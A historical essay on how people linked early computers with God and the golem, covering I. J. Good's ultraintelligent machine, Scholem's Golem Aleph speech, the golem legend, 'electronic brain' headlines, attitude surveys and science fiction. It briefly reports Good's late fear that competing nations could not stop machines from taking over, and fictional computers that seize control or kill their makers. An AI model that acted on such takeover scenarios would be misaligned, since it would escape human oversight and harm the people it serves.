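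Good also had a non-religious reason for expecting extremes. A machine much more capable than all its makers can probably do a great deal of good or a great deal of harm. He was confident that its value would be enormous, but not that it would be positive. An economist named Carter had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good took this figure as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain".

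Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build the machine. A megakeynes is a billion times that sum, so if the value were certain to be positive, the project would be worth the money even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. This argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should bet on God, however small the chance that he exists, because the possible reward is infinite.

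A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that some other god might punish people for making the bet. Good's argument faces the same difficulty because the sign of the payoff is uncertain. If success has a 60 per cent chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40 per cent chance of costing one, the expected value is 0.2 of a megakeynes, and the project still looks worthwhile. If the percentages are reversed, the expected value is minus 0.2, and every pound spent making success more likely does harm on average. The size of the stakes therefore makes the question important without settling whether to build the machine.

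Good considered more than the two extremes of Utopia and extermination. He wondered whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. He also expected people to fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" love them. People use those words about God, but also about parents and kings. Good's argument for an explosion would be the same without Utopia or extermination, because it concerns what machines could do, not what they would do with people.

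### A small probability for God

Good did not believe in God when he wrote about the *deus ex machina*. According to Barrat, he stopped believing after his sister, a dancer, died in a theatre fire. But he was also a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a probability for a claim and revise it as evidence comes in, and a Bayesian has a technical reason not to be completely certain that God does not exist.

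This is because evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Somebody who gives God a probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence 81 times as likely if God exists as if he doesn't would change these to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Somebody who starts at zero stays there however strong the evidence, because zero times any number is zero.

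Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician and friend of Good's, told Barrat that some time before he died, Good raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1 so that he could learn from any new evidence. The story is second-hand, and the figure may not be exact. If it is true, Good must have decided that zero was the wrong starting probability, since no evidence can move a Bayesian from zero.

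Good's own recorded remarks about God are more playful. He taught at Virginia Tech from 1967 until he retired. He arrived in the seventh hour of the seventh day of the seventh month of that year, and the university put him in apartment 7 of block 7. He told Banks that he had a "quarter-baked idea" that God sends more coincidences to people the more they doubt "Her existence", which gives them evidence without forcing them to believe. He added that the coincidences would presumably stop once he believed the theory. This suggests that Good enjoyed using God as an example in problems about evidence, much as he had enjoyed using a god as a name for a machine.

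### From survival to extinction

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and emphasised both its promise and its dangers. He suggested that somebody should start an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in which computers would help countries to cooperate. Wiener had worried about push-button war, and Good hoped that the same kind of machine might promote peace instead.

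Neither of Good's main forecasts came true. The 20 years forecast in the IBM report ran out around 1979, and its upper limit of 30 years had passed by 1990. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. These failures count against his sense of timing but don't affect his argument, which concerns what would follow from such a machine whenever it arrived.

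When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he supplied a short biography of himself in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton kept a copy and later gave it to Barrat, who had until then thought of Good as an optimist. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote that he thought "we are lemmings" and that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

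Good presumably meant that building the machine would probably destroy people, although the revised sentence strictly means that they cannot become extinct unless they build it early. He did not withdraw his claims about machines designing better machines, and the note depends on his still believing them. He added a reason to doubt that people would insist on a docile machine before going ahead. A country that waits until it knows how to control its machine may fall behind one that doesn't wait, so each has a motive to hurry even if all would be safer going slowly. In 1970 he had hoped that computers would help countries cooperate, but by 1998 he expected competition between them to decide the matter.

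Rough Type's *The last invention* describes a similar change in public feeling, from seeing the last invention as deliverance to seeing it as demise, and suggests that people changing may explain this more than computers changing. Good's own change of mind came with an argument about competition, which readers can assess regardless of his mood. The argument is brief, though, and he stated it as a suspicion.

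Few readers could have known about any of this before Barrat published the note. When Virginia Tech reissued Good's paper as a technical report in 2005, its opening sentence still contained the word "survival". The reissue also kept the line about the *deus ex machina*, which Good had repeated in the 1998 note, directly after the remark about lemmings. He evidently thought the line, which he had first used for a machine that would save the human race, also suited one that would destroy it.

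## The golem as a name for the computer

Gershom Scholem gave a speech in 1965 welcoming a working computer as a golem, the same year that Good jokingly described an imaginary machine as a god. Scholem was a historian in Jerusalem and the leading authority on Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. His speech compares the computer with a golem point by point, and much of it is comic.

### Golem Aleph

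The Weizmann Institute of Science, in the Israeli town of Rehovot, built the country's first computer, the WEIZAC, under the mathematician Chaim Pekeris. It cost about $50,000, roughly a fifth of the institute's annual budget, and made its first calculation in 1955. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's first computer to be celebrated in Rehovot*, the machine predicted the exact location of a point in the Atlantic where high and low tides never occur, and later measurements confirmed it.

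By 1963 Pekeris's team had finished a successor. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* says that Scholem heard the news and suggested the name "Golem Aleph", which means something like Golem No. 1, since aleph is the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name, which he did on 17 June 1965. The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* dates the speech to 1969, which cannot be right because the magazine *Commentary* printed it in 1966.

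Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, reverses the order of events, saying that Scholem proposed the name when the institute asked him to give the address. The library's version seems more likely, because it explains why a scientific institute would have a historian of mysticism dedicate its computer.

The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the institute had that day begun using a computer "nicknamed the 'Golem'". The machine was based on the Illinois computer but worked to 19 decimal places instead of 13. Pekeris's department hoped to follow it with a "Super Golem" that could forecast the next day's weather. This was almost certainly the machine Scholem named, rather than an earlier one, because it cost $800,000, sixteen times as much as the WEIZAC, and the next Golem did not appear until 1972. The report therefore probably dates from 1963 or 1964.

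Scholem probably did not take the name from Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, which came out in 1964. By the library's account, he suggested it when he heard that the computer was finished, in 1963. He also already knew the golem legend well, having written a scholarly study of it.

### Twenty-two letters and two digits

Collet (2008) says in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot* that Scholem started from a kabbalistic story about the prophet Jeremiah and his son. After three years of study, they combine the letters of the alphabet and make a man, who bears the words "The Lord God is truth". The man takes a knife and scrapes away the first letter of *emet*, "truth", which leaves *met*, "dead". Jeremiah tears his clothes at the blasphemy. The man explains that, now that they have made a man as God did, people will say there is no God in the world except Jeremiah and his son. They destroy him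 by writing the alphabet backwards.

This golem can talk, and he does not attack anybody. He warns that people will worship whoever can make a golem, a danger closer to Wiener's gadget worshiper than to a machine out of control.

Scholem said that the old golem depended on mystical combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters, which Kabbalists believed were the building blocks of the world, while the new one used only 0 and 1. He thought the old Kabbalists would have been glad of the simplification, and said, "This is progress" (quoted in Gelbin 2021, *The Golem*).

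The golem resembles the computer in that someone gets a lifeless thing to act by putting symbols in exactly the right order. The 22 Hebrew letters are also easy to encode in binary, using five digits for each letter, since five digits have 32 combinations and four have only 16. But Kabbalists believed the letters had power in themselves, which engineers don't believe about binary digits. If everyone agreed to write 1 for 0 and 0 for 1, the computer would work just as before.

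Scholem's other comparisons are lighter. The old golem was powered by the name of God and the new one by electricity. The golem of Prague had a human form, but of the computer he said "External beauty has been denied to him", and he hoped to find out in due time what spiritual beauties lurked inside. The old golem grew when it flew into a rage, but he correctly expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them. He doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes. The new one seemed able to learn, which Wiener had given as the main reason for worrying about machines, but Scholem congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on it.

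What both golems lacked, on Collet's account, was speech, and the spontaneous intelligence that speech reveals.

Scholem ended by complaining that the institute had never raised the money for his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, and had preferred applied mathematics and "its sinister possibilities". He resigned himself and told the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

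Scholars interpret this wish differently. Gelbin finds the speech optimistic and thinks Scholem wanted to reclaim the golem from hostile Christian writers. Apprich, in *Introduction*, quotes the same words as evidence that both golems bear "the imprint of destruction". Gelbin's reading seems to fit the tone better, since Scholem gave no reason to think that a machine for calculating tides might destroy anything, and the wish comes straight after the line about demonology. Still, the joke works only if the audience knows that the golem of Prague ran amok.

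### How the golem got out of control

The golem appeared in Jewish texts for centuries before it was portrayed as dangerous. The word occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means something like an unformed embryo. In the Babylonian Talmud, a rabbi called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. Two other sages create a calf and eat it. Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, compares Zeira's test to Turing's. Today's chatbots would have been able to answer Zeira.

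The *Sefer Yetzirah*, or "Book of Creation", derived all of creation from ten numbers and the 22 Hebrew letters. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in the Rhineland used it as a manual for making a golem. According to Schäfer, they shaped a figure from unworked soil, recited long tables of letter combinations over it until they believed it had stood up, and then recited them in reverse to return it to the earth. The golem had no practical use; its makers wanted to show their piety and come closer to God. It was not a servant that might disobey, though their instructions warned that small errors could have grave consequences.

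Stories about golems that did work came later. A Polish Kabbalist wrote in about 1630–1650 that Rabbi Eliyahu of Chełm had made a golem that did hard work for him for a long time, until he removed the word *emet* from its neck and it turned to dust. Nothing goes wrong in this version either, and Rubin (2013) finds that golems are only very rarely hard to control in stories from the early modern period.

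An important exception is a letter published in 1674, in which the German poet Christoph Arnold, a Christian, claimed that Jews regularly made golems to help with the housework. According to Arnold, these golems grew a little every day, and their makers had to rub out the first letter of *emet* before the golems became too strong. A Rabbi Elias, probably the same Eliyahu, let his grow so tall that he could no longer easily reach the word, and when he finally tried to deactivate the golem, it fell and crushed him. Gelbin regards this letter as the template for most of today's golem stories. In the eighteenth century Rabbi Jacob Emden told a milder version, in which the golem only slaps its maker. Johann Jakob Schudt, a Christian scholar, retold the tale in 1714 as an example of Jewish sorcery, and Jakob Grimm republished Arnold's version in 1808.

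Rabbi Löw died in 1609, and Lüdicke notes in *Legendary Prague* that nobody ascribed a golem to him until two hundred years later. Gelbin traces the attribution to young Jewish writers in Prague from the 1830s onwards, whose golem helps around the house until it gets out of control. One of them, the physician Leopold Weisel, wrote a version in which the rabbi comes to no harm. Weisel also called Löw "a skilled mechanic who made himself an automaton", explaining the golem as a machine about a century before electronic computers existed.

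According to the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, the story set in Chełm was as popular as the Prague one for most of the nineteenth century, and the Prague story became more popular only around 1900. The golem's best-known task, defending the Jews of Prague against their persecutors, also comes from the later versions. Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, popularized it in a 1909 book that he supported with forged documents, which some people still believe. Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* examines six "proofs" that Löw had made a golem, which a rabbinic journal printed after a rabbi in Brooklyn denied it.

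Schäfer calls Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, one of the tales Wiener used to warn about literal-minded machines, a direct descendant of the golem story. Gelbin says, more cautiously, that Jewish authors of the 1840s first suggested this, and that Goethe's 1797 poem served as a model for later golem stories. The plot is much older than either, since Lucian told it in Greek in the second century. The tale of the apprentice may therefore have influenced the story of the runaway golem as much as the reverse, so it is hard to say which is the source when a later writer warns that a machine will not stop.

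### Rabbi Löw's descendants

There is a story that some of the founders of computing were descended from Rabbi Löw, and Scholem probably helped to spread it. According to Collet, Scholem complimented von Neumann and Wiener by calling them the rabbi's spiritual descendants, and said they had contributed more than anyone to the magic behind the modern golem. He was not making a claim about their families.

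Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian-born expert on aerodynamics who had advised the young von Neumann on his studies, did claim to be a direct descendant of Löw. He was very proud of it and considered Löw the first genius of applied mathematics. Collet accepts the claim but gives no family tree. People could easily have mixed up von Kármán's ancestry with Scholem's compliment to the other two, but there is no proof that the story began this way.

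Wiener's family had a different legend, that they were descended from the medieval philosopher Maimonides. He heard of it at fifteen, when a teacher mentioned it to his father, who confirmed that the legend existed but doubted that it was true. This was how Wiener found out that he was Jewish. Collet says he later liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of Löw, but she cites no source, and Wiener does not say so in either of his two passages about the golem. Some people include Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, among Löw's descendants, but this seems to be hearsay.

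Non-scientists made such claims too. In 1938 the Prague journalist Egon E. Kisch called himself a direct descendant of Löw and wrote "We could use a golem like that" when the Nazis attacked. Even if such descent were proven, the ancestor would be a distinguished scholar whom nobody credited with a golem during his lifetime.

The physicist Wolfgang Pauli had a better family connection to the legend than any of the computer pioneers, since he came from the family of Wolf Pascheles, the Prague publisher who had printed Weisel's version. Pauli applied the image to physics rather than computers, and he was entirely serious. In a 1954 letter, he wrote that physics had produced the atomic bomb, had become detached from the physicist and his soul, and so had turned into "a sort of golem".

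### A brainless machine

At about the same time, people in Israel seem to have used the word as an insult. Itamar Even-Zohar, a literary scholar at Tel Aviv University, recalled in an academic mailing-list exchange, *Golems* (Fraade, Hardison and colleagues, 1990), that people called computers "the golem" when his generation first heard of them in the 1950s. They meant that computers had no brains, and he thought the name was probably a pun in response to "electronic brain", which Hebrew speakers used before they had their own word for the computer. He also quoted a song from his childhood that tells a *golem*, a stupid fellow, to take a hammer and do some work instead of standing idle.

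Even-Zohar was writing more than thirty years after the event, and he offered his explanation of the pun as a guess. Parts of what he remembered are easy to confirm. The National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM* reports that Israeli newspapers announced a powerful "electronic brain" in the years of the WEIZAC. Vudka notes that several rabbinical sources use "golem" for a simpleton, and that in modern Yiddish a *goylem* is an idiot or a clumsy person. An essay in the magazine Sapir (2023) also notes the Yiddish meaning and remarks that it is the opposite of intelligence. The joke would therefore have come naturally to many Israelis, but this does not show how many of them made it. A newspaper or letter from the 1950s that used the word this way would be much better evidence than a memory.

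If Even-Zohar was right, Scholem may have adopted an existing nickname for computers, though no source says so. His remark that both golems lacked intelligence would then be a more learned version of the joke behind the nickname.

A machine's name is unreliable evidence of what people felt about it. In April 1955 Jacques Perret, a professor of Latin philology at the Sorbonne, suggested that IBM France call its new machines *ordinateurs*. In his letter, which Collet quotes, Perret pointed out that the Littré dictionary lists the word as an adjective for God, who puts the world in order. It became the normal French word for a computer, and people use it without thinking about God.

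"Golem" kept more of its associations, but not all of them were frightening. Even-Zohar knew the frightening version of the legend. In the same message, he wrote that Rabbi Löw had put the golem to sleep for ever because he could not control it, and that nobody may climb to the attic of the Prague synagogue where its life is supposed to have ended. Yet he remembered the computer's nickname as a joke about stupidity. One man's recollection cannot establish what Israelis in general thought about computers, but it suggests that people who called a computer a golem in those years were not necessarily afraid of it.

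## Newspapers, surveys and science fiction on the electronic brain

Headline writers were largely responsible for the phrase "electronic brain", which Even-Zohar thought Israelis were mocking when they called computers golems. American newspapers were printing it by 15 February 1946, and over the next decade far more people probably met the computer through that phrase than through anything Wiener or Turing wrote about God. The metaphor is anatomical, with no religious content. But later surveys found many people in awe of computers, and some science fiction writers turned computers into gods, so the public may also have seen the computer in partly religious terms.

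### ENIAC, Mountbatten and Hartree

ENIAC, an army computer at the University of Pennsylvania, weighed 30 tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Time reported that some fifty leading scientists and mathematicians dined at the university and then went to see "the latest and greatest mechanical brain". Arthur Burks, who later edited von Neumann's work on self-reproduction, demonstrated ENIAC to the press. It added 5,000 numbers in a second, then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target.

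The computer scientist Martin (1995) reproduces the next day's headlines in *ENIAC*. The New York Herald Tribune ran "Electronic 'Brain' Computes 100-Year Problem in 2 Hours". A newspaper in Providence also put "brain" in inverted commas, which suggests that its editors knew they were using a figure of speech. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin left out the inverted commas and added that the machine "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

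In Britain the phrase caught on that autumn, when Admiral Lord Mountbatten spoke at an anniversary dinner for radio engineers. He described an electronic brain that would do work similar to that of the automatic part of the human brain. He said people were now devising machines that could exercise choice and judgment, and one of them could play chess. The Press of Christchurch, which had published Butler's letter about machines 83 years earlier, reported the speech under the heading *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). According to an unofficial copy of the Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946), Mountbatten also mentioned cookers that would make a dinner in minutes.

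Mountbatten used one biblical image, which he applied to scientists. He complained that they sat in ivory towers washing their hands of the results of their discoveries, and called this a "Pontius Pilate attitude", after the Roman governor who washed his hands before letting Jesus go to his death. The complaint would still make sense without the reference to Pilate. Wiener later used the idea of simony similarly, as both men drew on scripture to blame people for what they did with machines.

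The Times headed an article "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November. Martin traces it to an account of ENIAC that the physicist Douglas Hartree had published in *Nature* in October, but the date makes Mountbatten's speech a more likely prompt. Hartree, who had used ENIAC himself, disliked the headline. In a letter that The Times printed on 7 November, he insisted that such machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators (quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024).

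In 1949 Hartree supported this by quoting Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered the point the following year as "Lady Lovelace's objection", in the same list as the theological objection. One of the best-known arguments against thinking machines therefore entered the modern debate partly through a complaint about a newspaper's wording.

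Hartree did not stop people from calling computers brains. In July 1949, a month after Turing's dispute with Jefferson and the monk Trethowan in The Times, The Spectator (1949) still thought it necessary to tell readers that the new computer at Cambridge was "not a mechanical brain". Bowden, who later saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, began the preface to *Faster than Thought* (1953) by supposing that most people had heard of "Electronic Brains".

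### Five talks on the radio

Hartree had another chance to object in May 1951, when he gave the first of five BBC talks on computers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) is based on the BBC's transcripts, since no recordings survive. The talks went out on the Third Programme, an intellectual station whose broadcasts typically drew about 90,000 listeners in 1949. Jones finds that the speakers other than Turing, who gave the third talk, repeatedly assured listeners that the research was not leading towards the electronic brains of popular journalism. Hartree said that even a computer that changes its own instructions does so "literally and blindly and without thinking", because a programmer has worked out every change beforehand.

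The producer, Theophilus Stephen Gregory, had been a Methodist minister in the 1920s and later became a Roman Catholic. His main interests were philosophy and theology. He was responsible for most of the Third Programme's talks on computers in those years, including two in 1950 by MacKay, the physicist who later recommended reverent agnosticism to fellow Christians. Jones thinks the debate about electronic brains probably interested Gregory in a way it might not have interested a producer with scientific training.

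If so, a religious interest helped get computers on the air, but there is little sign that it affected what the engineers said. Maurice Wilkes, who designed the Cambridge computer and gave the last talk, recalled that Gregory gave him no briefing and asked him only to change how he pronounced certain words. Gregory probably did write the announcement introducing a repeat of Hartree's talk, and it called the subject "thinking mechanisms", the idea that Hartree had come to deny.

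### Headlines and laboratories

In 1993 Martin argued that journalists had given the public a false picture of the computer through misleading metaphors and technical exaggeration, while computer scientists tried to correct it. Her later paper presents some of the evidence, drawn from 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She found them among two computer pioneers' papers in the records of a lawsuit, and sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in their headlines. The recurring nouns described ENIAC as a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator or a computer, and the qualities attributed to it were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness.

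Martin assumed that this collection was representative, though people involved with the machines had kept the cuttings and may have kept the most striking ones. She also relied mainly on headlines, and gives examples of each type but no totals. Of the three dozen or so headlines she prints, the largest group calls ENIAC a calculator or a computer. Her examples show that many papers wrote about ENIAC as if it were alive, but not that most did.

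She has good evidence that some of the builders objected. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, made a point of telling the Baltimore Sun that the machine did not replace original thought. In October 1946 a pupil at the Lancaster Mennonite School asked him about doing algebra on a computer. Mauchly replied that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, so somebody has to do the algebra first, and that bigger and faster machines would increase the need to train students in mathematics.

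Martin also counts Turing among the objectors. She quotes a newspaper of November 1946 in which he criticizes the idea that a machine could completely replace the brain and warns that decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". This is very hard to reconcile with Turing's other writing. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves describes a long dispute in which Turing stressed that computers might outperform people intellectually and Hartree played this down. Gonçalves also contrasts the phrase about Nazism with Turing's hopes. The newspaper probably confused Turing with Hartree. If so, Martin's case loses its most famous example, and Turing's views count against it.

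Journalists also had help from computer makers and government. By Martin's own account, the press conference was a way to answer scientists who thought ENIAC a waste of money and to win public support for a successor. The president of IBM had insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights for an earlier computer, to make it look futuristic. The day before The Times printed Hartree's protest, a British government department announced the machine Turing had designed, calling it a "New Automatic Brain". In 1961 the president of Remington Rand, which made computers, repeated the claim that one leading American physicist with the right computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers.

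Companies had a commercial reason to deny the brain metaphor as well as to exploit it. Penn State reports on research by Yood, who thinks the image of a mechanical brain helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious about their jobs. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. The industry responded with a publicity campaign that included testimony before Congress. So when a computer company's representative said its machine could not think, the statement may have been an honest correction, a way to calm the customers' staff, or both.

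Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, reject the division between exaggerating journalists and sober scientists. They collected 1,240 articles from the index of *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, up to 1975, and chose about 100 from each to read closely. Researchers wrote many of the articles, and some of them made claims as extravagant as any headline. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that the designers of the great computing machines had copied their own brains without realising it. Five years later the mathematician John Kemeny wrote that we can conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity.

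Natale and Ballatore identify three patterns. First, writers described computers in terms taken from other fields, especially biology and psychology. A 1971 article was titled "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling", although the robot had only a sense of touch. Second, writers made up for present failures with predictions of future success. One suggested in 1960 that AI might help to cure cancer, reasoning that cancer is an error in a control system. Third, there was constant controversy. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Natale and Ballatore think that such criticism helped to keep the idea of a thinking machine alive because it kept people arguing about it.

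None of the three patterns is religious. Natale and Ballatore call the thinking machine a "myth", by which they mean a story that guides what people do, whether or not it is true. They also compare AI's persistent controversies with religious belief, which can coexist with doubt, but this is their own interpretation rather than a theme they found in the magazines. They did not search for religious words, and an article could have mentioned God without affecting any of their patterns. Still, they would probably have noticed such language if it had been common in 200 articles about thinking machines.

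Their evidence limits Martin's claim more than it refutes it. Most of the objectors she cites built or used calculating machines in the 1940s, and they knew how much work it took to do a calculation on one. Walter and Kemeny were interested in brains and in what machines could do in principle, and they wrote for readers who followed science. A newspaper that wanted to call computers thinking machines could therefore find experts who supported the idea.

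### Useful and awesome

To learn what the public made of all this, Robert S. Lee carried out a nationwide survey of Americans in 1963 and published his analysis in 1970. He found two sets of beliefs. In one, the computer is a beneficial tool, and in the other it is an awesome machine that thinks for itself. Martin quotes five of the statements that people with the second view accepted:

- computers "can think like a human being thinks";
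- they "sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people";
- "there is no limit to what these machines can do";
- "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening";
- they are "so amazing that they stagger your imagination".

Lee found that the two sets of beliefs were independent, so knowing how useful someone thought computers were did not help predict how much awe that person felt. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 people in 100 call computers useful and 40 find them awesome. If the views are independent, about 28 people hold both, and awe is equally common (40 per cent) among those who call computers useful and those who do not. If awe had been a kind of hostility, it would have been rarer among those who thought computers useful. Wiener's gadget worshiper, who both admires and uses machines, could exist under this result, but such people would be no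 more common than expected by chance.

The fourth statement uses the newspapers' phrase, so somebody who agreed that "electronic brain machines" were frightening may have been reacting partly to the name. Agreement with any of the five statements also indicates awe, so a person who tends to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would appear to be in awe.

Martin notes that the press had been presenting these images for almost 20 years and concludes that it shaped the attitudes. That is plausible, but nobody had asked the same questions before the headlines of 1946, and she does not compare people who read such articles with people who did not. Films, advertisements and the machines themselves could have had a similar effect. She reports that a significant number of people still held the awed view in surveys up to 1991, long after the electronic brain had gone out of fashion. The belief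 that machines can be smarter than people is much less mistaken now than it was in 1963.

Perry Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, published in December 1983, reported on a survey in Australia. Lee's respondents had seen computers as tools and as thinkers, but the Australians were very concerned that computers would take jobs and dehumanise people, and uneasy about how much control computers could have over their lives. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade, but the surveys were nearer two decades apart, since Lee asked his questions in 1963 and Morrison, by Martin's dating, asked his in 1981.

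A change over time is also hard to separate from a difference between two countries. American polls from the years between help a little. Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987), in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*, mention a 1971 national poll in which slightly more than half of respondents thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while an even larger share thought computers would improve life. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), more than a third felt that computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they took more jobs than they created. The Australian worries were therefore not peculiar to Australia or new in the 1980s.

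Martin cites Morrison's survey as evidence that awe persisted, while Morrison emphasised change. Both could be right, since people can still find a machine amazing after they start to worry about what it will do to their jobs. The worries are about employers, offices and governments, and are closer to Yood's cartoons than to Wiener's devils.

### Whether awe is religious

People feel awe before God, but also before mountains and great musicians. The German theologian Rudolf Otto gave the best-known account of religious awe in 1917. He used the word "numinous" for the part of holiness that remains after setting aside goodness and everything else that reason can discuss. It includes dread, a sense of overwhelming power and urgency, and an encounter with something "wholly other". In *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, Hipple (2020) applies Otto's idea to computers in science fiction and argues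 that people tend to treat any sufficiently impressive power as divine.

Some of Lee's statements fit Otto's description. A machine with no limit to what it can do sounds overwhelming, and "strange and frightening" is close to dread. But the first statement says that computers think as human beings do, which is almost the opposite of "wholly other". The newspapers had encouraged this comparison with people by calling ENIAC a whiz kid and a mechanical Einstein. None of the about three dozen headlines that Martin prints mentions God, the Devil or the soul, and the closest to the supernatural is a "Magic Brain".

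In a passage that Hipple quotes, Otto writes that something incomprehensible, mighty and fearful offers an analogy with the numinous, but he classes people's reactions to such things among "natural" feelings. By his account, a person who trembled at ENIAC would have had an experience that only resembled a religious one. C. S. Lewis, who took the idea of the numinous from Otto, contrasted the fear of a tiger in the next room with the feeling of someone who believes a mighty spirit is in the room. Most of the fears that Yood and Morrison describe are like the fear of the tiger, because people expected quite definite harm.

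The two also respond differently to explanation. The historian Oscar Handlin, whom Martin quotes, wrote in 1965 that for the public the machine was "also magic", because people understood what it did but not how it worked. Awe of that kind should fade once somebody explains the machine. In The Spectator (1951), Wilkes gave the example of a computer that deciphers messages, which could count how often each letter occurs and try the most common letters first. It would speed up after a few sentences, slow down when the language changed, and then speed up again as it "learned" the new one. He thought such a demonstration might impress an audience until somebody explained the secret. What Otto had in mind would survive explanation, because nobody can explain it completely.

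In the 1970s, Creative Computing reported that only 25 per cent of American adults and 31 per cent of young people believed computers were beyond the understanding of a typical person. Better evidence of religious feeling would be people praying to a computer or obeying it out of duty, or at least a finding that awe of computers went together with religious belief or practice. Neither Lee's five statements nor the published results of the later surveys provide such evidence.

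Hipple's own examples of worship come from television and film. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, villagers feed and revere a computer called Vaal, which controls their weather and strikes intruders with lightning. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer takes over the world and tells its maker, Forbin, that in time he will regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". Forbin answers "Never!", though Hipple finds his defiance hollow. Five years before the film, Good had suggested that people might come to love ultraintelligent machines. These scenes suggest that scriptwriters thought audiences would find such devotion believable, which is some evidence, though rather indirect, about the audiences themselves.

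### Computers in the stories

*Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) surveyed the printed stories for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. Ascher taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College. Her bibliography includes 28 works of fiction, from Butler's *Erewhon* to stories published in 1962. She says her survey is not all-inclusive but does not explain how she chose the works.

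Ascher found that machines turning on their makers had been a major theme early on but no longer were. Her older examples include Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", in which a chess-playing machine strangles its inventor after he checkmates it. She suggested that the theme seemed to have declined partly because she had left out robots, the natural successors to such machines. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, had also made obedient robots more popular with writers.

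In her reading, most of the stories leave responsibility with people. They must do the creative work, decide whether to use a computer for good or evil, and give careful instructions, because computers follow them literally. In one story, a railway is thrown into confusion after somebody leaves a seemingly minor detail out of the program that runs it. Its author was giving the same warning as Wiener did with his jinni and monkey's paw, but without using magic.

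Judging by Ascher's descriptions, about six of the 28 works contain something religious. In H. Beam Piper's "Graveyard of Dreams", the people of a distant planet search for a lost computer, and a young man who has studied on Earth realises they want "a machine god that they can bring all their troubles to". In J. Anthony Laguna's "The Predicting Machine", the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in 2200. It answers "One world under God", and further questions reveal that this is because humans are extinct. In another story, a computer begins to type "Who am I?", and one of the men who built it is called Dr. Golemacher.

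George R. Price's "The Maker of Computing Machines" is an allegory in which the machines stand for people. A Maker has given his machines goals and the ability to reach them by indirect means, and he realises too late that he should have added benevolence. His son wants to destroy the machines before they get over the wall around their field, but the Maker replies that there is no need, because they will destroy themselves. Price was using computers to comment on religion, as Wiener did a few years later with checkers.

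A religious title can mislead here too. Nigel Balchin's "God and the Machine" is about a man who finds people too dishonest and builds a machine to play checkers. When the machine is about to lose, it picks a random digit and cheats if the digit is even. The plot fits Wiener's interest in creators who play games against their creatures, but God does not appear in Ascher's summary of the story.

Ascher found three of the religious stories, by Laguna, Price and Arthur C. Clarke, in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. People who worked with computers were evidently happy to read about God there, at least as entertainment.

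### Three machines and God

Clarke's story "The Nine Billion Names of God" appeared in 1953. The monks of a Tibetan lamasery believe that God created people to write down all his names, and that the world will have served its purpose once they finish. They have worked out that every name has at most nine letters in an alphabet of their own, so they hire a computer to print the possible combinations. The work would have taken them fifteen thousand years, but the computer will finish it in a hundred days. The two engineers who run it think the monks' belief is nonsense. Afraid that the monks will blame them when nothing happens, they slip away just before the end. On the way down the mountain, one of them looks up and sees that "without any fuss, the stars were going out".

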